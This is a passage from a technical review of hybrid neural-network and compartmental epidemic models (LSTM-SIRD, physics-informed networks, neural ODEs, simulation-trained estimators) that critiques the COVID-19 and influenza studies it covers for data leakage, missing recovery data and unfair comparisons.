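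Leakage can also come from the input windows. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examines LSTM studies in which the modeller cuts the series into input-output sequences before splitting them into training and test sets. Sequences from neighbouring dates overlap, so the same days can end up in both sets. Splitting the series by date before cutting each part into sequences keeps the sets separate. In the paper's experiments, short windows and long lags made the score more sensitive to leakage.

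Chandra and colleagues compared a chronological split with a random one. For the chronological split, they trained on data up to 15 May 2021, shortly after the peak of India's second wave, and tested on data through 27 September. For the random split, they shuffled the same data. Each input contained six values spaced two days apart, spanning 11 days, so the shuffled sequences overlapped heavily.

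| RMSE, daily cases | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| India, LSTM | 19,734 | 35,540 |
| India, encoder-decoder LSTM | 10,732 | 62,595 |
| Delhi, LSTM | 1,568 | 266 |
| Maharashtra, LSTM | 4,762 | 1,925 |

For India as a whole, the encoder-decoder LSTM (one network that condenses the input and a second that generates the output) had an RMSE almost six times lower under the random split than under the chronological split. For Delhi and Maharashtra, the random split gave higher errors. The two RMSEs for a place aren't comparable, because the random test days came from the whole period, including both peaks, while the chronological ones came from the months after the second peak. The higher errors therefore don't rule out leakage.

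Even so, Chandra and colleagues concluded that the encoder-decoder network with a random split generally performed best, and they used models trained on random splits for their two-month forecast.

### Ten weeks ahead

For longer forecasts, the two-step method runs in a loop. The LSTM's β and μ go into the SIRD equations, and the resulting S, I, R and D go back into the LSTM with the rates. The loop doesn't predict mobility or test positivity, so Bousquet and colleagues kept both at their last observed values throughout the ten-week forecast. The model forecast rising infections in France, Germany and South Korea and a slight fall in the United Kingdom. The data appear to end in spring 2021. The paper came out in February 2022, long after the forecast period, but it doesn't compare the forecast with what happened.

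Small errors in β matter a great deal at this range. While nearly everyone is susceptible and deaths are few, the number infectious after t days is:

I(t) = I(0) × e^((β − γ)t)

If γ = 1/14 and 10,000 people are infectious, β = 0.10 gives about 74,000 infectious people after 70 days, and β = 0.11 gives about 149,000. The ratio is e^(0.01 × 70), or 2.01, whatever the value of γ. South Korea's error of 6.3% would be harmless for a forecast of a day or two. If β were 0.10 and its forecast were 6.3% too high every day for ten weeks, the predicted number of infectious people would be 55% too high. Near β = 0.071, where R0 is 1, an error of this size can also change whether the predicted number rises or falls.

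Bousquet and colleagues also ran scenarios with mobility 30% above or below normal. Higher mobility sharply increased predicted infections in France, Germany and South Korea. The network learned the link between mobility and β from a single year in which governments imposed lockdowns as cases rose. Testing, mask use and caution changed along with mobility that year, and the network cannot separate their effects, so the scenarios are best read as extensions of a past correlation.

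### Gains over a plain LSTM

Deng (2020), in *Dynamics and Development of the COVID-19 Epidemic in the United States*, used a model with susceptible, infectious, isolated, recovered and dead groups to calculate β and γ from daily US data starting on 12 April 2020. Deng smoothed the data with a seven-day average because many agencies updated their figures weekly. An LSTM and an ordinary deep network then forecast β and γ for 35 and 42 days from 31 July. Deng did not compare this two-step model with an LSTM trained directly on the counts, which it should outperform if the equations help.

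All four forecasts had γ overtaking β between 17 and 19 August, after which the epidemic would start to die out. The infected population would peak at 3.2 to 3.3 million. The two networks' peaks differed by only about 1%, but both networks were trained on the same data and could easily share an error. US cases did fall during August 2020, so the forecasts got the near-term direction right, but the epidemic didn't die out. The country had 4,562,038 confirmed cases on 31 July and, according to *Optimizing COVID-19 vaccine distribution across the United States*, 16,113,148 on 14 December. *A Deep Learning-Enhanced Compartmental Model and Its Application in Modeling Omicron* later applied similar steps to Omicron data from China.

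Deng's peak implies that more than half of all Americans who had ever tested positive would still be infectious in mid-August. The likely cause is that recoveries were missing from the data. Li and colleagues chose Italian data for their model because US recovery figures were largely missing.

The same problem affects Feng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Data driven time-varying SEIR-LSTM/GRU algorithms*, who did compare their hybrid with plain networks. They set the incubation period at six days and solved the SEIR equations for the rates on each day:

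γₜ = (Rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ)/Iₜ

Eₜ = (Iₜ₊₁ − Iₜ + γₜIₜ)/σ, with σ = 1/6

βₜ = (Eₜ₊₁ − Eₜ + σEₜ)N/(IₜSₜ)

Here R includes deaths and γ is the total removal rate. The mean γ for the US was 0.018, which implies that people stayed infectious for about 55 days, and the reproduction number averaged 1.9 over more than eight months. The formula for β subtracts quantities that were themselves calculated by subtracting counts, which magnifies reporting noise. The standard deviation of the daily β was nearly three-quarters of its mean.

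Feng and colleagues trained their networks on 240 days of US data and forecast the last 21 days of December 2020. Feeding the forecast rates into the SEIR equations lowered the LSTM's RMSE for active cases by 24% but raised the GRU's by 21%. The SEIR-LSTM had the lowest percentage error for active cases. Its error for removed cases was 1.88%, against 1.65% for the plain LSTM, although Feng and colleagues write that it had the lowest error for both. They also adjusted the number of units and training rounds partly based on the network's performance on the test data, so those 21 days were no longer an independent test.

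Kumar and Susan (2024), in *Epidemic Modeling using Hybrid of Time-varying SIRD, Particle Swarm Optimization*, fitted β, γ and the death rate for each week using particle swarm optimisation. Thirty candidate sets of rates ("particles") start at random values between 0 and 1. In each round, every particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best set it has found and partly towards the best set any particle has found. After up to 200 rounds, the best set becomes that week's estimate. A two-layer LSTM then forecast the rates for the next four weeks, and the SIRD equations converted them into infected cases.

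| RMSE on the test period | Plain network | With epidemic equations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, US active cases, LSTM | 164,687 | 125,023 | −24% |
| Feng and colleagues, US active cases, GRU | 148,185 | 178,907 | +21% |
| Feng and colleagues, US removed cases, LSTM | 271,232 | 237,405 | −12% |
| Feng and colleagues, US removed cases, GRU | 590,707 | 279,496 | −53% |
| Kumar and Susan, US infected cases | 27,836 | 23,528 | −15% |
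| Kumar and Susan, India infected cases | 3,814 | 1,887 | −51% |
| Kumar and Susan, UK infected cases | 37,479 | 24,629 | −34% |

Kumar and Susan's hybrid had the lowest error in all three countries. They also tested the fitted SIRD model without an LSTM. In the United Kingdom, that version had an RMSE of 26,582, so the equations accounted for about 85% of the hybrid's improvement over the plain LSTM, and forecasting the rates with a network accounted for the rest. The equations accounted for 73% of the improvement in India and 47% in the United States.

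This suggests that the equations were often more useful than the network, but the evidence is limited. Each country has a single four-week test period. For the US, a network with about 8,000 weights was trained on about 37 weekly values of each rate.

Li and colleagues modelled each Italian region's own epidemic with a simplified three-parameter SIR equation, and used an LSTM only to estimate infections arriving from neighbouring regions, which no one had measured. They trained the two parts together on 81 days of data and tested them on the next 32 days. For forecasts seven days ahead in Lombardy, the hybrid's RMSE was 0.035% of the population, or about 3,500 people in a region of ten million, compared with 0.066% for an ordinary neural network and 0.2% for the equation alone. Three days ahead in Emilia-Romagna, however, the equation alone had less than half the hybrid's error. Li and colleagues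 did not include a plain LSTM in these tests.

*How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026) catalogues simple combinations of neural networks and epidemic models that fail when the data show only part of the epidemic and transmission keeps changing.

The two-step method sets the rates before the LSTM starts training, so the network can learn to extend a bad estimate but cannot correct it. *BeCaked* describes a model that combines the two steps. An LSTM processes the past counts, a second network converts its output into β, γ and μ, and backpropagation trains both networks together.

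## Neural networks constrained by the epidemic equations

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) includes the epidemic equations in its training, whereas the two-step method uses them before and after training. The input is a time, such as day 40, and the outputs are the values of S, I, R and D on that day, along with β, γ and μ in some versions. Training adjusts the weights until the curves lie close to the reported counts and nearly satisfy the SIRD equations. Maziar Raissi and co-workers developed the method for problems in physics, hence the name.

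### Data misfit and equation misfit

The loss of a PINN has two parts. With each group written as a share of the population, so that N drops out, and with hats on the network's outputs, the data part is the usual average squared error over the n reported days:

L_data = (1/n) Σ [(Ŝ − S)² + (Î − I)² + (R̂ − R)² + (D̂ − D)²]

The equation part uses four residuals. Each is the left side of a SIRD equation minus its right side, so it is zero when the curves obey that equation:

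r₁ = dŜ/dt + βŜÎ

r₂ = dÎ/dt − βŜÎ + (γ + μ)Î

r₃ = dR̂/dt − γÎ

r₄ = dD̂/dt − μÎ

L_eq = (1/m) Σ (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)

The m times in this sum, called collocation points, don't have to be days with data. The network is a formula in t, so a computer can calculate the slopes dŜ/dt and so on exactly, by applying the chain rule layer by layer. The total loss is:

L = L_data + λ L_eq

The weight λ sets the trade-off between fitting the counts and satisfying the equations. If λ is small, the curves can follow every bump in the counts while violating the equations, and the estimated rates then mean little. If λ is large, the curves are smooth and obey the equations but may miss the data. In the extreme case, the network can predict no infections at all, because if Î is 0 and the other groups stay constant, all four residuals are 0 for any β, γ and μ.

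Weights also matter within each part of the loss. In the example city, where 1% of people are infectious, doubling the death rate from 0.002 to 0.004 changes r₂ and r₄ by 0.00002 each, while a 1% error in β changes r₁ and r₂ by 0.000027 each. An unweighted loss therefore penalises the 1% error in β almost twice as much as the doubled death rate.

The more freely the rates can vary, the less the equations restrict the network. Few sets of curves satisfy the equations if the rates are constant for the whole period, but almost any set does if the rates can take any value on any day. As long as the four groups add up to the whole population, setting β = −(dŜ/dt)/(ŜÎ), γ = (dR̂/dt)/Î and μ = (dD̂/dt)/Î makes every residual zero. The PINN then does much the same as Chen and colleagues' division, but on smoothed counts.

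### Constant rates

Shaier, Raissi and Seshaiyer (2022), in *Data-driven approaches for predicting spread of infectious diseases through DINNs*, tested the simplest case, in which β, γ and μ are constants that training adjusts together with the weights. They simulated an epidemic from the SIRD equations with β = 0.191, γ = 0.05 and μ = 0.0294, and trained a network with four layers of 20 units on 100 points. It recovered all three rates to within about 2%, even when the starting guess for β could lie anywhere between −382 and 382. When they added 20% random noise to the data, the estimates were off by 1% for β, 7% for μ and 13% for γ.

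Shaier and colleagues then used 310 days of US data, from April 2020 to February 2021, and obtained β = 0.0176, γ = 0.0046 and μ = 0.0001. These are a tenth or less of the published values that they had used for the simulation. They suggest that the data differed from those behind the published values, or that the real rates changed over time. The fitted removal rate (γ + μ) of 0.0047 per day would keep people infectious for about 213 days, which suggests another cause. Most recoveries were probably missing from the data, as they were in the US data that Feng and colleagues used. The published values are also a poor basis for comparison, because they imply that 37% of infectious people die, while the fitted values imply about 2%.

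Shaier and colleagues also report an accurate forecast of the last 30 days, which they say they withheld from the network. But they describe the training data as 31 points, one for every 10 days. Sampling all 310 days at that rate would give 31 points, while sampling only the first 280 would give 28 or 29, so the training data may have included the last 30 days.

### Daily and weekly rates in three states

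Long and colleagues let the rates vary over time in two versions of their model. In the daily version, one network with four hidden layers of 60 units outputs S, I, R, D and the three rates for each day. In the weekly version, they trained a separate network for each week and treated that week's β, γ and μ as constants. Because a week has only seven daily counts per series, they fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the counts and took extra training points from it. These points contain no new information. Each weekly network has about 11,000 weights, fitted to four series of seven observed values.

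Long and colleagues added the data and equation parts of the loss without weights. When they solved the SIRD equations with the fitted rates, the errors were largest at the start, when few people had recovered or died. The errors were also smaller for the weekly rates than for the daily ones, and they concluded that weekly rates are more accurate and stable. The smaller errors show a closer fit, but training a new network for each week makes a close fit easier. Their printed algorithm multiplies μ by D instead of I in the last equation. This is probably a typing error, since their statement of the model is correct, but it would distort μ if the code had it too.

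The LSTM forecast each week's rates from those of the previous three weeks, so it had at most 23 training examples per state. With so little history, it had almost no basis for predicting an abrupt change such as the one it missed in Texas.

The estimates for Texas are also implausible. Re swung between 0 and 4, and a value of 0 would mean that nobody in the state was infecting anyone. In the SIRD equations, Re equals new infections divided by removals, so a batch of late-reported recoveries pulls it towards 0, and a gap in reporting them pushes it up. New Mexico's Re was more plausible because it fell to 1 in August, when the number of infectious people started to decline.

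### New York's missing recoveries

New York's Re stayed above 1 from the end of March to the end of September 2020. The data came from the COVID Tracking Project, which collected figures from the states. We can check the result against three dates in its *Published data* (2020). The fourth row below subtracts recoveries and deaths from cases.

| New York State, 2020 | 30 April | 5 July | 2 September |
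|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to date | 304,372 | 397,131 | 436,218 |
| "Recovered" to date | 54,771 | 70,968 | 75,203 |
| Deaths to date | 18,321 | 24,904 | 25,336 |
| Infectious, by subtraction | 231,280 | 301,259 | 335,679 |
| Currently in hospital | 11,598 | 832 | 445 |

In the two months to 30 April, the state averaged about 5,000 new cases a day. The average from then to 5 July, based on the COVID Tracking Project's figures for that day, was about 1,400, and by 2 September it had fallen to about 660. The number of patients in hospital fell by 96%, but the number of infectious people, calculated by subtraction, rose by 45%.

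Because the infectious group keeps growing in these data, any network that fits them closely has to return an Re above 1. From 30 April to 5 July, the data contain 92,759 new infections and 22,780 removals, which gives an average Re of 4.1. From 5 July to 2 September, they contain 39,087 new infections and 4,667 removals, so the calculated Re about doubled, to 8.4, even though new infections fell by more than half.

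The cause is the "recovered" row, which counts only patients discharged from hospital, according to *Tests reported*, a set of notes on the state's data. *COVID-19 Outbreak*, a report on New York City's first three months, puts the death rate at 9.2% among confirmed cases and 32.1% among hospitalised ones. Even if every death happened in hospital, at most 29% of confirmed cases were admitted, so at least 71% could never appear as recovered. In the data for July and August, only about 79 people a day left an infectious group of more than 300,000, as if people stayed infectious for 11 years.

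If we assume instead that people are infectious for ten days after their positive test, the infectious group is the last ten days' cases. At the average daily rates above, that is about 50,000 people in March and April, 14,000 in May and June and 6,600 in July and August. The group shrinks, so Re was below 1 on average, and the unrecorded recoveries are enough to explain the result. With only three dates, we can't rule out short periods when Re was above 1, and the epidemic may still have been growing when the data start on 30 March.

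The missing recoveries also made New York easy to forecast. Almost nobody leaves the infectious group in these data, so its size changes slowly and smoothly. At the pace of July and August, a forecast that repeated the last value would have been only about 5% off after four weeks.

### A network for quarantine strength

A PINN's loss penalises violations of the equations but does not rule them out. In a neural ODE, a network supplies all or part of the rate of change, and a numerical solver calculates the epidemic's course from it. When the network supplies only one term of an epidemic model, the curves follow the model's other terms automatically, and the loss only has to measure the fit to the data. Training repeatedly solves the equations with the current weights, measures the distance from the data, and works backwards through the solution to find how each weight affected that distance.

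Dandekar and Barbastathis (2020), in *Neural Network aided quarantine control model estimation of global Covid-19 spread*, used a network for the one part of the epidemic that they had no equation for, the effect of quarantine. They kept the SIR equation for S and added a group T of infected people in quarantine:

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + Q)I

dR/dt = γI

dT/dt = QI

The quarantine strength, Q, is the fraction of infectious people who enter quarantine each day. A network with ten hidden units calculates Q from S, I, R and T. The model has only 63 trainable parameters, including β and γ. While nearly everyone is susceptible, its reproduction number is β/(γ + Q).

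They trained the model separately for Wuhan, Italy, South Korea and the United States, starting on the day of the 500th case. The loss compares the logarithms of I and R with those of the data, so a 10% error counts the same at 1,000 cases as at 100,000. The last column below gives Re calculated from the lowest and highest Q.

| Region | β | γ | Q | Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 1 | 0.023 | 0.8–1.1 | 1.22 to 0.89 |
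| Italy | 0.74 | 0.032 | 0.4–0.7 | 1.71 to 1.01 |
| South Korea | 0.68 | 0.004 | 0.4–0.8 | 1.68 to 0.85 |
| United States | 0.69 | 0.008 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.69 to 1.13 |

Q rose at about the time governments tightened their restrictions, for example in Italy in the week before mid-March. Dandekar and Barbastathis conclude that fast, strict quarantine halted the spread. However, β is constant in this model, so Q includes every reduction in transmission, even those due to school closures, masks and general caution.

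The values of Q are also less certain than they appear in the table. Subtracting 0.3 from both β and Q leaves the growth in infections unchanged while nearly everyone is susceptible. For the United States at its lowest Q, the subtraction would raise Re from 1.7 to 3.6. The day on which Re crosses 1 is more reliable, because Re is 1 when β equals γ + Q, and subtracting the same amount from β and Q keeps them equal.

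The Wuhan model, trained on data up to 3 March, agreed well with later data, but the number infected had already levelled off in late February. The US forecast was a harder test because cases were still rising steeply when its data ended on 1 April. Dandekar and Barbastathis forecast that infections would level off at about 600,000 and that Re would fall below 1 by 20 April if policies continued. Their figure of about 227,000 infected Americans at the start of April appears to be the total number of confirmed cases by then. Total confirmed cases had passed 4.5 million by 31 July.

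They also had trouble with US recoveries. Training all the numbers together overestimated infections because of under-reporting, so they estimated γ first, held it fixed, and fitted the rest to the infection counts alone.

### Rates from one-day steps

In *Epi-DNNs*, Ning, Jia and colleagues (2023) solved the epidemic equations one day at a time, using a separate network for each of β, γ and μ, with time as the input. Starting from each day's reported S, I, R and D, they calculated the next day's values with the Runge-Kutta method, which averages four estimates of the slope, and compared them with the reported values. The loss has a separate weight for each of the four groups. They applied the method to the Omicron outbreak in Shanghai from February to May 2022.

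*EPI-KAN* (Anbiya, 2026) kept this loss almost unchanged but used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), which trains a curve for each connection between units instead of the single weight used in an ordinary network. Each curve combines 30 cosines and 30 sines with adjustable heights and frequencies. The data cover the 2021 Delta wave in Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia.

Anbiya set the loss weights by hand for each country. For Indonesia, they are 1 for S, 500 for I and R, and 20,000 for D. For Malaysia, the weight on D is 4,000. These large weights compensate for the small death counts, but Anbiya gives no rule for choosing them.

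The first of two versions, Model A, fitted the number of infectious people with an RMSE of 0.41% of the peak in Indonesia, 0.4% in Singapore and 0.07% in Malaysia. Its inputs are today's values for the four groups and the change in each from today to tomorrow. The rates have to reproduce these same changes, so a close fit is expected. Model A also has about 207,000 trainable parameters, while Indonesia's data contain about 1,200 values. Model B uses only today's values. It fitted Indonesia and Malaysia about as well as Model A did, but its RMSE was 4.8% of the peak in Singapore, where the number of infectious people fluctuated more.

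Only Model B can forecast, because Model A needs the next day's data. Model B's β was far too high over the 30 days after training, so Anbiya reduced it to 17% of the forecast value for Indonesia and 30% for the other two countries. β was probably too high because S only falls and R and D only rise, so these inputs soon leave the range seen in training, and nothing constrains the fitted waves outside that range. Anbiya justifies the factors by saying they bring the forecast rates into proportion with the training rates, but gives no method for choosing 17% before seeing the results.

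Each forecast also starts from that day's real counts and reaches only one day ahead. Even with the scaling, the predicted number of new cases was within 50% of the true number on 23 of 30 days in Indonesia, 25 in Singapore and 26 in Malaysia. It was within 25% on 16, 12 and 17 days, respectively.

### Four ways to fail

Su and colleagues took such hybrids apart and tested one design after another, mostly on simulated epidemics where they knew the truth.

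Su and colleagues first trained neural ODEs that contain no epidemic equations on the first 20% of an epidemic simulated with the SIR equations, then used them to forecast the other 80%. One version predicted S, I and R directly. Another compressed the data into a few hidden numbers, predicted how those would change, and converted them back. Both had access to data on all three groups and were required to keep the groups non-negative and adding up to the population. Both fitted the training period almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest. Many functions for the rate of change can fit the early rise but differ later, when susceptible people run out.

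In the second experiment, they trained the compressed version to predict five steps forwards and five backwards from many starting points. The forecasts were still wrong, whether the network was given data on all three groups or only on infections. Predicting backwards adds no information about groups that are missing from the data.

Next they used a physics-informed loss with constant rates and placed collocation points across the whole time span, including the forecast period. The forecasts were accurate on SIR data, even from infections alone. This test was favourable because the loss used the same equations that had generated the data.

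With SIRS data, in which immunity wanes at a rate δ, the forecasts were accurate only when the network had data on all the groups. When it had only infection data, its estimates for the other groups and its long-range forecast were wrong, because different combinations of lost immunity and transmission can produce similar infection curves.

The fourth design was a neural ODE that keeps the SIRS equations and uses networks to supply the transmission, recovery and immunity-loss rates. It reproduced a simulated SIRS epidemic from infection data alone, but failed to follow the successive winter waves in real US data for influenza-like illness (flu symptoms, whatever the cause). Su and colleagues attribute this to seasonal changes and waning immunity, which infection counts alone can't separate.

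### EpiNode

Su and colleagues' remedy, EpiNode, keeps the SIRS equations and adds explicit information about trend and season:

1. Split the infection series up to the forecast date into a slow trend, a seasonal wave and a remainder.
2. Extend each part into the future. The trend continues as a straight line, the last seasonal cycle repeats, and the remainder stays at its average.
3. Feed each part, with some of its earlier values, into its own neural ODE.
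4. Combine the three results in another network, which returns β, γ and δ within a range set for the disease.
5. Solve the SIRS equations with these rates to get the forecast of I.

Training compares only the infections with the data and gives more weight to the last days before the forecast. The second step matters a great deal for influenza because, before the epidemic equations are applied, it already predicts that next winter will resemble the last one.

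EpiNode was compared with nine other types of model on four simulated epidemics and one real series. The table lists the strongest competitor in each case. EINN is a physics-informed network, latent ODE is a neural ODE for hidden variables, and KAN-ODE is a neural ODE that uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN).

| RMSE by dataset | EpiNode | LSTM | Strongest competitor | EpiNode's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
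| SIRS, constant rates | 0.0022 | 0.0324 | 0.0046 (latent ODE) | 52% |
| SIRS, periodic rates | 0.0195 | 0.1310 | 0.0247 (EINN) | 21% |
| SIR | 0.0223 | 0.1132 | 0.0305 (EINN) | 27% |
| SEIRS | 0.0041 | 0.0815 | 0.0111 (latent ODE) | 63% |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.0093 | 0.0224 | 0.0209 (KAN-ODE) | 56% |

The reductions of 21 to 63% are relative to competitors in their default configuration. For EpiNode, Su and colleagues searched for the best decomposition and delay settings for each dataset, and they don't say which data they used to judge those settings. Part of the gap may come from this tuning. Some competitors also ran under conditions they weren't designed for. EARTH, for example, models spread between regions but had data from only one. The competitors don't include a forecast that repeats last year's season, which would show how much the networks and equations add to step 2.

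The influenza figure covers one region of eight south-eastern states and a forecast period with one winter. EpiNode predicted the timing of that winter's peak to within about a week, while five other models placed it 28 weeks late. It underestimated the peak by 0.018, compared with about 0.06 for the models that missed the wave. In one Midwestern and one Northwestern region, it underestimated a steep rise that had no close precedent in the training data. Su and colleagues attribute these errors to irregular waves and a shift between the training and forecast periods.

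Su and colleagues also report that the inferred rates lie within the true ranges, but this is not evidence that the rates are correct, because step 4 confines them to a preset range. Two other choices affect the estimates. EpiNode starts with nobody immune, which is unrealistic for influenza in July 2022. After each step, it also mixes 90% of the new state with 10% of the old one for stability. Infections change by only 90% of what the SIRS equations give, so rates that fit the data are about 11% too high.

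In a more informative test on the simulated epidemic with periodic rates, Su and colleagues counted how often the inferred rates moved in the same direction as the true ones. For β, EpiNode was right 66.7% of the time and EINN 59.8%. EpiNode was right 50.6% of the time for the recovery rate and 41.3% for the immunity-loss rate, while guessing would give 50%.

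## Neural networks trained on simulated epidemics

Each PINN that Long and colleagues trained describes one place and period, so new data require a new network. A network can instead learn from thousands of simulated epidemics and then estimate the rates of any number of real ones:

1. Choose a range for each parameter, such as β from 0 to 1, and draw a value at random from each range.
2. Simulate an epidemic with these values and record the daily counts.
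3. Repeat the first two steps many thousands of times.
4. Train a network to predict the parameters from the counts. The right answers are available because the modeller chose them.
5. Enter real counts into the trained network, which returns an estimate.

Nearly all the computing happens before the real data arrive, so estimating the parameters from those data is very fast. Some networks return a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single value, a method called neural posterior estimation (NPE). According to *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026), once the network is trained, NPE takes a fraction of a second for a stochastic epidemic model, regardless of population size.

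If the simulator has no reporting delay, the network cannot estimate one, and a delay in the real data will distort its estimates of β or γ. The estimates also depend on the ranges from which the parameters are drawn in step 1. If half of the simulated epidemics that match a curve have β = 0.2 and half have β = 0.4, a network trained on squared error returns the average, 0.3. A different set of draws would have given a different average. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) learns the distribution of the parameters from measles data for many UK cities instead of fixing it in advance, which improved predictions of average incidence.

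In another variant, the network replaces only the equation solver. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) trains a PINN once on synthetic data covering a wide range of parameters. A conventional random search then uses the trained network to find the parameter values that best fit each new stretch of data.

### Seven-day windows in Romania

Petrica and Popescu (2023), in *Inverse problem for parameters identification in a modified SIRD epidemic model*, estimated β, γ, μ and the reporting fraction ρ from each seven-day window of Romanian COVID-19 data. In their model, ρ applies to infections and recoveries but not to deaths.

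They drew β and γ from 0 to 1, μ from 0 to 0.01 and ρ from 0.01 to 1. Uniform draws had represented small values poorly in an earlier attempt, so they divided each range into seven equal parts and simulated 10,000 epidemics for each of the 2,401 combinations of parts. However, 24 million uniform draws would also put about 10,000 epidemics in each combination, so the division can't have changed the mix of parameter values much.

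Most of the simulated epidemics were unlike Romania's. In six out of seven, γ was above 0.14, so people were infectious for less than a week. The simulations also started with up to 20% of the population infectious. Romania reported about 3,900 new infections a day on average. If people stayed infectious for two weeks, about 54,000 were infectious at a time, or 0.5% of the 10 million that Petrica and Popescu divided their counts by. Only about 3% of the simulations started at or below that level.

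The networks had four hidden layers and 14 inputs: the numbers of infectious and recovered people on three days and the number of deaths on eight days. Petrica and Popescu proved that fewer values would be enough to determine the parameters if the counts followed the equations exactly, but they found that more inputs gave steadier estimates.

A single network did not predict the parameters well, so they trained ten, each on a random 70% of the simulated epidemics, and averaged the results. One network's errors depend partly on its training sample, and errors that differ between networks tend to cancel. If each network's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average of ten is:

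σ² × [r + (1 − r)/10]

Averaging the ten networks removes 90% of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only 45% if r = 0.5. Any two of the ten training samples share about 70% of their epidemics, so r was probably well above 0. Averaging also can't remove errors that all ten networks share because of something missing from their simulator.

The estimates of ρ ran from about 0.1 to 0.9, most of the range the simulator allowed. They put true infections at between 1.1 and 10 times the reported number. To make forecasts, Petrica and Popescu kept each window's four parameters constant and solved the SIRD equations forward.

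| Mean absolute error | 10 days | 30 days | 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 66.8 | 212.0 | 531.0 |
| Infected | 1,636 | 13,732 | 32,418 |
| Recovered | 752 | 4,734 | 14,694 |

Between 10 and 45 days, the error for deaths grew eightfold and the error for infections twentyfold. Petrica and Popescu attribute this growth to changes in the parameters over time, which a forecast with constant parameters can't capture.

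The ten-day forecasts also had an advantage over the 30- and 45-day ones. Because Romania's reporting changed and had gaps, Petrica and Popescu replaced each day's figure with the average of the previous two weeks, and their charts compare forecasts with these smoothed figures. A smoothed figure ten days ahead still includes four or five days that were already known when the forecast was made, while one 30 or 45 days ahead includes none. Petrica and Popescu don't report how a forecast that repeats the latest value would have scored.

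### Four networks and a conventional method

*Can Machines Learn Respiratory Virus Epidemiology?* (Tessmer, Ito and Omori, 2018) compared an LSTM with three other networks and with approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). ABC also uses simulated epidemics but has no training step. It measures the distance between the observed curve and each simulated one, and keeps the parameters of the simulations that are close enough.

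Researchers simulated 100,000 outbreaks in a population of 2,225 with a stochastic SEIR model and trained three neural networks to recover R0 and the rates at which people become infectious and recover. The three were a feed-forward network, the same kind of network with the day number as an extra input, and a convolutional network, which applies small filters along the time series.

On simulated outbreaks with R0 below 3, the LSTM had the largest errors, up to nearly 0.6. ABC, the network with day numbers, and the convolutional network had errors of around 0.2. The convolutional network's error stayed at that level until R0 reached 3.8, then rose to about 0.7 at an R0 of 5. The ordinary network estimated R0 at just under 3 for almost every outbreak with a true R0 above 3.

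For real outbreaks, where the true value is unknown, *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference* (2026) gives no accuracy scores, while Tessmer and colleagues compared their results with published estimates.

| Estimate | Mumps, R0 | Measles, Re | Influenza, R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies | 3.6–4.5 | 1.5 | 1.23 |
| ABC | 3.74 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| Feed-forward network | 4.07 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
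| Feed-forward network with day numbers | 3.92 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network | 4.21 | 0.96 | 2.84 |
| LSTM | 2.71 | 1.08 | 1.84 |

The influenza results show that low error in simulation does not guarantee accuracy on real outbreaks. The convolutional network's typical error in simulation was 0.2, but its estimate for an outbreak at a New York school was 1.6 above the published value, which fell outside its 95% interval of 2.08 to 3.35. Tessmer and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the case data, so the intervals reflect chance variation in the counts but not any mismatch between the simulator and the real outbreak.

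The mumps figures are less independent than they look, because Tessmer and colleagues converted the methods' estimates of Re to R0 using a vaccination coverage of 72.7%. The conversion multiplies each estimate, and any error in it, by about 3.7.

The networks were faster than ABC only for large batches of outbreaks. The LSTM took 364 minutes to train and then 0.06 minutes per outbreak, compared with 0.65 for ABC, so it saves time only after about 600 outbreaks. The ordinary network, which trained in 68 minutes, needs about 110. The difference in time per outbreak grows with more simulations, because ABC compares each new outbreak with all of them. Tessmer and colleagues also found that the networks were less accurate with wider parameter ranges and sensitive to changes in the simulation's starting conditions.

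### Calibrating models of individual people

An agent-based model simulates each person separately, including whom they meet and whether they catch the disease. A single run can take hours, so finding parameters by repeated simulation is slow. In *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models*, Najafzadehkhoei, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026) trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a series forwards and backwards, to estimate the parameters in one step. They call the method DeepIMC.

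The network takes 60 days of new infections, the population size and the recovery rate, and estimates the number of contacts per person per day, the probability of transmission per contact, and R0. In an SIR model, R0 times the recovery rate equals contacts times transmission probability, and a small penalty in the loss discourages outputs that violate this. The simulated populations had 5,000 to 10,000 people, an R0 of 1 to 5, and 5 to 15 contacts per person per day.

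Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues tested DeepIMC on 5,000 new simulated epidemics against a version of ABC that searches step by step through the parameter values.

| Mean absolute error | ABC | DeepIMC |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1.89 | 0.059 |
| Contacts per day | 6.20 | 1.04 |
| Transmission probability | 0.129 | 0.072 |
| Time per epidemic | 77.40 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

DeepIMC was 33 times faster than ABC and estimated R0 very accurately, but the comparison favoured it. The network received the true recovery rate as an input, while ABC had to estimate it. ABC also ran for only 2,000 steps, half of which Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues discarded. The median error in R0 was 0.0075 for ABC and 0.0123 for DeepIMC, so a minority of very inaccurate runs caused ABC's large mean error.

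The stated ranges imply an average true transmission probability of about 0.053, so a network that always returned zero would have a mean error of 0.053, less than DeepIMC's 0.072. Either the test used other ranges, or the network learned nothing useful about this parameter. Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues report that estimates of at least one parameter tend to default to its average. Ten contacts with a 3% risk each produce about as many infections as five with a 6% risk, so they are hard to tell apart from the infection curve. Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues argue that this matters little if the purpose is to reproduce the curve.

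DeepIMC and ABC were also fitted to the first 60 days of COVID-19 cases in Utah. DeepIMC gave much narrower prediction intervals with similar coverage, though neither method matched the early weeks well. DeepIMC's intervals were narrower partly because it returns one set of parameters, which leaves out the uncertainty about their values. The comparison used the same 60 days as the calibration, so it did not test forecasting. Utah's population of more than three million is also far outside the range on which the network trained.

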